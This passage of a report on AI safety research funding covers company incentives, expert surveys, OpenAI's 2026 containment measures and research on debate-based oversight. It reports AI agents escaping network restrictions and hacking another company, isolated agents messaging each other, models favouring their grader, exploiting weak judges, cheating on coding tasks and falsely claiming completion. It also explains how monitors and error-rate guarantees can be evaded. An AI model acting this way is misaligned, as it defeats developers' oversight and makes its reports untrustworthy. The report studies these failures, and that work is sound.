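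Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked how much each kind of research would help each company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Model organisms did badly on all three. A company that trains a deceptive model may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. It may also weaken its position in court, since a company that knew how its product could go wrong is more likely to be found negligent. And the experiment does little to improve the next model.

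They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money. Control also had no papers, but they didn't list it, so they seem to have expected companies to become more interested in it. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests they were right.

### Growth across the whole field

No comparable count of the three companies' papers seems to have appeared since. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted accepted papers across the field and found that AI safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025 safety overtook AI ethics, which had 1,213 papers. The study's main subject is research on racial harm, which did not grow along with safety at the leading machine learning venues.

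These figures are good evidence that researchers no longer ignore safety in general. They are much weaker evidence about research on loss of control, because a paper on stopping a chatbot from insulting people and a paper on detecting a deceptive agent can both count as safety. They also combine companies with universities, so they don't show whether the companies' share rose or fell.

### What specialists thought deserved more money

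Another way to look for gaps is to ask researchers where extra money would help. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that also published the 2024 count. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 research areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part. Most respondents who gave their background worked in universities, industry or nonprofits, and only one gave government as their main affiliation.

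Respondents gave each area they knew a rating from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

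| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.3 | 3–4 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and awareness of tests | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.2 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 9 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.0 | 4 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 8 |
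| Preventing self-exfiltration | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.0 | 4 |

Forecasting new abilities ranked first in the survey, followed by tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, tests for deception, and the monitoring of agents. Control ranked 15th, or 13th without two areas that miss the survey's cut-off of 4 for both ratings. Traditional machine learning theory ranked low, which is awkward for the Alignment Project because it has funded a lot of theory. However, the survey question favoured work that could show results within two years.

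The exact ranks are unreliable because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the importance of forecasting had given it 4 instead of 5, forecasting would have dropped from first place to third. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had even fewer ratings.

Respondents thought preventing self-exfiltration was important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. They took a similar view of several other security problems, such as protecting model weights and controlling who can use a system. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year for all its work.

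The survey measured how promising research areas were rather than how neglected, since respondents did not have to estimate how much work was already under way. O'Brien and colleagues argued separately that tests for dangerous abilities were underfunded relative to their importance, although companies, nonprofits and government institutes were all working on them. Five survey respondents who favoured research on anticipating new dangers volunteered that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent.

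Respondents also wanted funders to prioritize monitoring that would operate outside direct government control, because tools for monitoring AI agents can resemble tools for monitoring people. This preference is compatible with public grants, but it is a reason for caution about a state laboratory that builds and runs such tools itself.

### Unpublished work

Companies can do a lot of safety research without publishing a paper. They may want to keep attackers from learning how a safeguard works, or competitors from using a method that also makes models more capable. Sometimes the researchers don't want to spend a month writing up the results. The 2024 count also left out findings that companies made public in other forms, such as blog posts.

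Companies may also discourage publication for less defensible reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in most kinds of work). He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

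Unpublished research may make the company that did it safer, but it helps others much less. A low paper count may therefore understate how much research companies do, while fairly reflecting how much they share.

Spending would be a better measure than papers, but companies rarely say how much they spend on safety research. Some of their public promises about it, however, are specific enough to check.

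### Promises that didn't last

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to research how to keep AI systems much smarter than people aligned with human goals. It promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. No such system existed, so this was an unusually direct commitment to research beyond current products.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after less than a year. People familiar with its work told reporters that it never received anything close to the promised share. According to The Decoder, at least seven people working on the safety of future AI left OpenAI in the months after November 2023. They included the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and two members whom the company dismissed over alleged leaks. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August, and quoted Leike's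 complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

Some researchers who left OpenAI stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who wanted to concentrate on safety, and Sutskever started his own company. But researchers who change employers lose the computing power they were promised. A promise that a company can withdraw without penalty is also a poor substitute for a budget that someone outside the company controls.

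Anthropic's most relevant policy change came in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November, the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. Dropping the commitments did not cut any research budget, but it may have weakened the incentive to do the research. A company that has promised to stop until it has an adequate safeguard has a clear commercial reason to look for one, because every month of searching delays its next model. Without the promise, the company can continue while the research is unfinished. But a company that pauses alone lets its rivals move ahead, and they may be less careful.

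### What OpenAI did after its agents escaped

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against the claim that companies neglect this research. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

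The same document gives a rare figure for the computing power a safeguard requires. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, but now required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this requires additional computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, or roughly 200 extra chips for every 1,000 running those models.

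The stronger safeguards didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent that should have been working offline found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI wrote in its incident report, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

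The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the timing. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. The work didn't stop until about two and a half hours after that. Under the rule OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. Either this alert didn't have top priority or the staff missed the deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though this would help little if people took two hours to give the order.

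OpenAI also set its strongest models to look for ways through its new barriers, and they found some, including new routes to the internet, according to the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The day before, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

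Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The short delay cost the company sales in a very competitive market, which gave it a direct financial reason to find out why the model had failed.

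Most of this work concerned internal models, so it counts as both ordinary security and research beyond the products OpenAI sells. Much of it was engineering, however. Disconnecting a training system from the internet makes it safer today, but doesn't show how to supervise a system that can outwit its supervisors.

OpenAI's spending also came late, and the delay was mainly in using what outsiders already knew. Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face hack. Respondents to the 2025 survey had already rated agent monitoring among the most promising areas, and Redwood Research had done much of the early work on control with money from philanthropists.

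Evidence from one company also can't show what the rest of the industry does. OpenAI has published an unusual amount about its failures, partly because its agents broke into another company's systems and outsiders investigated. A competitor with fewer published incidents may have better safeguards, or it may be checking less carefully.

### Research on models that please their graders

Companies have also contributed to less applied research, such as work on whether a model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to seek high scores from its grader instead of doing what people want. This matters for loss of control because a model that mainly sought high scores could behave badly whenever it predicted that the grader would not detect it.

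In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it chose. Later versions sided with the grader more often, so the training itself appears to have strengthened this tendency.

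In December, van der Weij and colleagues followed with *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that training on more varied tasks with the same computing power favours strategies that work on all of them. Seeking reward is one such strategy, since every task has a grader. The researchers came from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

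The first study resembles the model organism research that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, since the researchers deliberately altered models to expose a dangerous tendency. OpenAI took part, and the results were unwelcome for any company that relies on reinforcement learning. An outside group could hardly have done the experiment alone, because it required versions of o3 from the middle of training. But nonprofit researchers worked on both studies, so neither shows what the companies would have done without their involvement.

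### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In early autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report dated 9 October, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

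The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

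The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the material it says the researchers mishandled, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. A company can have good reasons to protect details of its security while outsiders are examining a break-in, but it can also use the rules protecting those details to get rid of people whose questions have become inconvenient.

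Both accounts, however, concern information that was leaving the company. Balesni's project needed several companies to share what they knew, and it could benefit all of them. Under the economic argument, each company has too little reason to fund such work. An employee doing it also depends on an employer that decides what counts as sensitive. Government scientists have confidentiality rules too, and AISI withholds some of its research, but no AI company can fire those scientists.

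The dismissals came soon after OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team. The team had monitored catastrophic risks, and OpenAI gave its work to other groups in August, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's reasons. Safety specialists could be more effective inside the teams that train models, but moving them there could also leave nobody whose main job is to think about the worst outcomes. OpenAI was spending heavily on containment that same month, so the reorganisation does not show that it had lost interest in safety.

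### Problems companies take up and problems that stay thin

Companies seem readiest to take up a problem when it has appeared in their own model, others can blame them for it, and engineers know roughly what to build. Containment met all three conditions after the Hugging Face hack, and deception met them when GPT-6.1 Astra failed its alignment tests. This fits Wei Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems, although OpenAI's leaders treated some well-known dangers as urgent only after an accident.

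Multi-agent safety is one research area that can be divided in this way. OpenAI now runs very large groups of agents, including 10,000 that it used on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In July, agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages through an internal service, and OpenAI later had its testers look for other ways agents could communicate. It had strong reason to do so because the agents and the computers were its own.

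A company has less reason to study how its agents interact with those of other companies. Delaney and colleagues gave the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs interacted in ways nobody had intended and the stock market briefly lost about a trillion dollars. If agents from five companies caused something similar, it might be impossible to say whose fault it was, and no company could reproduce the problem by testing only its own models. A public body could test the systems together, or pay a university to do it.

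Companies also seem likely to keep doing little research on safety by design. It had two papers in the 2024 count, and Delaney and colleagues doubted that it would make current or near-future products more useful while existing methods kept working. A system designed to be provably safe might well be less capable at first. Much of the known funding comes from outside the leading companies, including ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI and AISI's grant to LawZero. Whether this is a good use of public funds depends on whether the approach can work at all, but governments are probably not paying for work that a company was about to do anyway.

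Safety cases are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are still a goal, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Companies have begun this work, but they have more incentive to finish a document that lets them continue training than to look for flaws in its argument. OpenAI learned of one such flaw when an agent disproved one of its assumptions.

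Companies are not neglecting alignment, since they publish on it, employ many of the leading researchers and say they are investing more. But this work has yet to produce a method they can depend on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI keeps models contained during research because alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. When employees start using a model for ordinary work, it leaves containment and can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, along with monitoring and automated filters. Models must pass alignment tests before they get this access, but the tests are of limited value if a model can recognise them.

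Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that technical work inside individual labs "will not be enough". He mainly asked for laws and shared standards, and did not call for a larger state research budget. He did want governments to develop common ways of measuring how far AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors. A company could devise such a measure, but its competitors would have little reason to trust the results.

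## Whether research can usefully run ahead of the systems

Public money can only fill the gaps that companies leave if researchers can learn something about a system before anyone builds it. Results from today's models may not carry over to later ones. Geoffrey Irving gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In about 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but readily wrote racist poems. Such surprises are one reason critics call research on future systems speculative.

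Irving described three ways to learn something about future AI systems before they exist. Researchers can experiment on the strongest models available, design a small experiment that reproduces one problem they expect in stronger systems, or describe the future system mathematically. AI companies mostly experiment on their strongest models. The agenda that UK AISI's alignment team published in May 2025 relies more on small experiments and theory.

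### Stand-ins for a stronger system

Sandwiching tests an oversight method on a task where an expert knows the right answer but the supervisor doesn't. The model's ability usually lies between theirs, hence the name. Suppose a model reviews contracts better than a law student but worse than an experienced lawyer. Researchers ask the student to judge the model's reviews, first alone and then with a second model's criticisms of them. They compare the student's verdicts with the lawyer's. If the criticisms close most of the gap, the method lets people supervise a model that knows more than they do.

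The test works only while people can still check the answers. UK AISI warns that tasks people can check easily may also be unusually easy for alignment methods, so good results could hide the failures that matter. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest drawing harder tasks from research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The model can't have read the results, but the researchers know which conclusions held up.

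Researchers can test whether an alignment method repairs a fault by applying it to a model organism, a model deliberately trained to misbehave. In UK AISI's version, one team gives a model misaligned goals, using any data and training methods within a limit on computing power. Another team then applies the alignment method without knowing what the first team did, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. A method that can't remove a known fault from a small model is unlikely to deserve trust on a large one. Success is weaker evidence, because the test covers only the faults the first team thought of, and a goal that arose unplanned in a more capable model could be harder to find.

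To write a safety-case sketch, researchers assume that a future system exists and will work in a particular setting, write out the argument that it is safe, and mark each step that nobody can yet support. The claim "This agent will not sabotage its developer's research" is too broad to test, but a psychologist with funding and a few hundred volunteers could test a narrower one, such as "judges pick the right side in 90% of debates about computer code". AISI used such sketches to find problems it could give to specialists who had never worked on AI safety. A sketch shows which claims would have to be true for the system to be safe, but researchers still have to test them.

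*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. Engineers in established industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases mostly justify deploying a finished system. The criticism only partly applies to AISI's safety case sketch based on debate, because the sketch sets out how a developer should house, check and retrain a system that nobody has yet built.

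### How debate is meant to work

Debate is a method meant for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument, because each debater can steer it towards a point where the other is clearly wrong.

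Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One debater, the proposer, submits a large change to a program, and the other, the critic, objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that relies on an outside library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. A judge who could not have reviewed the whole change can settle the dispute by looking up the version number.

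In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, who all worked at AISI, set out the argument a developer would need. They imagine an AI agent, slightly better than people at AI research, that works inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by, for example, faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. In perhaps 12 hours it does one or two weeks of human work and sends out a paper, and the developer then resets the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

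1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when both sides play it well.
3. The agent will behave in use much as it did in training.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

A developer could offer evidence that the agent plays well by showing that further training no longer improves its play. But the agent might also have stopped improving because it avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for ruling this out but no reliable method, and they call this a major gap.

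The claim that the game rewards correct answers depends on both a mathematical proof and good judges. Nobody can check all of the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary one in which the debaters pursue every possible argument and people judge each one. That debate would take far too long, but a proof could show that a short debate reaches nearly the same verdicts. Even the exhaustive debate could be wrong if the judges shared a bias. It could also miss truths that people know only from experience, such as a good researcher's sense that a project will fail.

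To keep the agent's behaviour from changing, the developer keeps holding debates about its work and retrains it on the verdicts. Retraining comes after a mistake, so the method suits only settings where a few mistakes do little damage. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous systems will work in such settings. They hope the method could at least make an earlier system safe to use for alignment research.

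They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The sketch is still useful for choosing research, because it shows which discoveries would strengthen the argument. One commenter on UK AISI's agenda didn't expect debate to work but thought many of the smaller problems it raised would be worth solving for other methods.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Experiments on people revealed the best-known obstacle to debate. At OpenAI, the researcher Beth Barnes had human debaters argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules but could not fix one. As Irving told 80,000 Hours, a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, which doesn't persuade a judge.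 Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims 91 is prime and divides her claim into parts: it has no factor between 2 and 10, none between 11 and 20, and so on. Bob picks the first range and points to 7. Now suppose she makes the same claim about the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Bob knows that one part of Alice's claim is false but can't say which.

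This is a serious problem for the whole approach. UK AISI acknowledged in 2025 that theory therefore predicted that debate and other forms of scalable oversight would not make systems even approximately honest.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by having Bob estimate the probability that each part is true, instead of finding the false part. Alice must then choose a part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. The further off the estimate is, the more she earns. Suppose she has divided a false claim into ten parts and neither of them knows which one is false. Bob can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true part, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so she earns little.

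The drawback is that some true arguments lose too. The method accepts only stable arguments, meaning those that don't depend too heavily on any few of their parts. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho \times \varepsilon$$

for some small number *ρ*, even if the errors tend to occur together. Suppose the debaters agree that a drug works if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, and *ρ* is about 4. With a 2% chance of error in each study, the conclusion has at most about an 8% chance of being wrong. If only 50 studies support the drug, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, *ρ* is 50, and the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

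Alice's argument about primes is as unstable as an argument can be, because a factor in any one range would refute it, so Bob can defeat it without finding the factor. But Alice would also lose if she were honest and her claim were true, but she had only an unstable argument for it. The method can therefore be safe and still fail to answer many useful questions. Nobody knows how many questions in AI research have stable arguments.

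The proof has already needed a correction. According to a note in the July 2026 version, an earlier draft's main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. Those three then designed a simpler method with Brown-Cohen, who works at Google DeepMind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents this method, in which Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too unstable, in which case she loses, or picks a part at random for further debate.

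Random choice works because a stable argument for a false conclusion must contain many false parts. If Alice wrongly claims that most of the 99 studies support the drug, and says that 66 do, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. Bob has about one chance in four of picking a false one at random. If the debate continues through three levels with the same proportions, his chance of reaching a false claim that a person can check is at least one in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times raises that chance to about 99%, whereas checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

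With this method, honesty is the best strategy on every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that a method can't do substantially better on this class of problems if it uses only people's verdicts and assumes nothing about how they reach them. Going further will require knowing more about human judgement, so a government could reasonably fund psychologists alongside mathematicians. Irving did his share of the earlier paper at AISI, and most of his co-authors worked at universities or at Google DeepMind, so a state institute, universities and a company made progress together on a problem about systems that don't yet exist.

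### What a guarantee leaves open

UK AISI hopes to build on proofs like these to get asymptotic guarantees. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a training process will give a system a stated property if the process has enough resources, such as training time, accurate human judgements and network size. Its alignment team prefers this approach because tests on current models may reveal too little about stronger ones, and a complete proof that a real system is safe may be too hard. The guarantee doesn't show that a particular training run had enough of these resources, so a developer also needs evidence from experiments.

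Such a guarantee normally allows a small error rate, and the danger depends on where the errors fall. A system with an error rate of 0.1% makes 1,000 errors in a million decisions. If 100 of those decisions are critical and errors fall at random, the expected number of critical errors is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, and the chance of having none is about 90%.

If the system can choose where it errs, it could fail all 100 critical decisions and make another 900 errors without exceeding the limit. If it failed only the critical decisions, its error rate would be 0.01%, a tenth of what the guarantee allows. A developer who saw only the average error rate would think the system unusually reliable. To rule out even one critical failure in this example, the guarantee would have to allow less than one error in a million decisions.

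Buhl and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst about every error and restricting what the agent can do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that sabotaging a research project takes 50 bad actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions before the developer resets the data centre. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would take about ten bad actions, too few to sabotage the project. If it worked ten times as long without a reset, it would take about 100, which is enough. The argument fails if a single action could cause a disaster, or if the agent could coordinate its errors across resets.

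### Debates with real judges

Experiments on debate have given mixed results, partly because people and AI models respond to it differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates were about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three short turns each. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

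Debate raised the share of people who chose the correct statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Debate therefore helped people correct their mistakes, though random guessing would have scored 50%. Groups did better, with accuracy under weighted voting rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

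AI judges gained less from debate. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that may have been chance. Larger panels of AI judges didn't reliably help. Training requires so many debates that having people judge them all would be too slow and expensive, so developers would want AI systems to do most of the judging.

Human judges also have weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to decide who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They kept the evidence the same but rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a common bias, such as a preference for longer answers or technical language. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller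 in ordinary debates, because they used only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But training a system to win debates would also select for arguments that sway its judges.

Google DeepMind's Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the basic version, the judge saw only the solution. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its answers got worse. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong.

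With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and then stayed close to its peak instead of falling. Training against the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the two extra points because, on a task with no answer key, developers can't tell when a model has started to get worse, so they can't stop training at the best moment.

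In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its critiques to 150 words. They think models will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also told the model to give wrong answers, and training overcame the instruction, but they call this a relatively mild test. A model that acquired a misaligned goal in training might be harder to correct than one that was only given a bad instruction.

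In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the debater acting as critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could compare the critic with the judge in the same way before relying on the judge.

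Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds added nothing measurable. In the mathematical theory, however, debate is powerful because many rounds narrow a large question to a small one. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns, whereas people can debate for hours. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether a critic helps than about whether long debates could control much stronger systems.

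In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) tried to estimate how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between supervisor and system grows. The study measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 91%. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in computer code. Success fell further as the supervised systems became stronger. Even debate failed almost half the time, so no developer could base a safety case on it.

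### A precedent from encryption

Governments have prepared before for a machine that did not yet exist. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, which would break much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and state secrets. In December 2016, when no such computer existed, NIST, the standards agency that now includes CAISI, asked researchers around the world to propose replacement encryption methods.

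NIST received 82 proposals, and researchers spent years trying to break them. In 2022 two mathematicians broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of review, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break the old encryption. In a draft plan that November, it proposed phasing out the old methods by 2035.

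Research ahead of the threat therefore produced usable standards. It had to start early, because the standards took nearly eight years and replacing the old encryption will take about another decade. The public attacks were as valuable as the proposals, because they eliminated weak candidates before anyone had to depend on them. The new standards still rely on problems that mathematicians believe are hard but haven't proved to be, and researchers continue to find new attacks on related schemes.

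The main difference is that Shor had given the threat a precise mathematical description. Cryptographers could test a proposed scheme against his algorithm years before the machine existed, and they largely agreed on what counted as breaking a scheme. Nobody has described a misaligned superintelligence that precisely. Even a formal definition of honesty is on UK AISI's list of open problems. The obfuscated arguments problem is closer to the encryption case because theorists can state it exactly, which probably helps explain their progress on it. A funder who wants early research to be usable should value work that turns a vague worry into a precisely stated problem, even if it doesn't solve the problem.

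### Two years or ten

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. He added, "It could be 10 years", and said he hoped it would be.

Public grants move slowly by comparison. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to the announcement of its awards, and its projects can last two years. If a similar fund opened in January 2027 and kept the same schedule, it would announce its awards in August and get its last results in the summer of 2029. Developers might have no time to use them. If superintelligence takes ten years, a government could run several rounds, each building on the last.

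The history of debate also suggests that theory takes time. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, and Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their answer in 2025 and were still correcting it in July 2026. But few people worked on these questions for most of that period. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that alignment had enough known problems, most of them independent of one another, to occupy ten times as many theorists. More money could therefore speed up the work if funders paid for many projects at once.

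Governments can fund research without deciding which forecast is right. Experiments on judges and critics can produce results within months, so they are worth funding even if Irving's shorter forecast is correct. Longer theoretical projects are also worth funding, because the slower forecast is plausible and some projects may finish early.

Many researchers, including Resolution's founders, hope that AI will shorten the wait by doing much of the research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because models are better at tasks with checkable results, such as proofs.

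In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, warn against expecting too much from this plan. They consider a process in which AI agents help people judge whether the next, more capable model is safe. If they judge it safe, that model helps to judge its successor, and so on. They argue that even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the work, the process could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

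Alignment research includes many judgements that can't be checked against a known answer. Somebody has to decide, for example, what an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model implies about a large one. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, but not the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike any that a person would make, or use arguments that people can't follow.

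A large amount of research can create false confidence if the papers share an assumption. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If their errors all come from one shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is still 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be common when copies of one model, with the same training and blind spots, write most of the papers.

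Models already misreport their work, though people can still catch many of the errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. Undetected errors are the larger concern, and tests like these can't measure how common they are.

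In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Irving told 80,000 Hours that this also happens in AI capabilities research, because a failed attempt produces a weak model, which its developer eventually notices and fixes. A failed attempt to align a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Automation could therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, even if AI systems were equally good at both.

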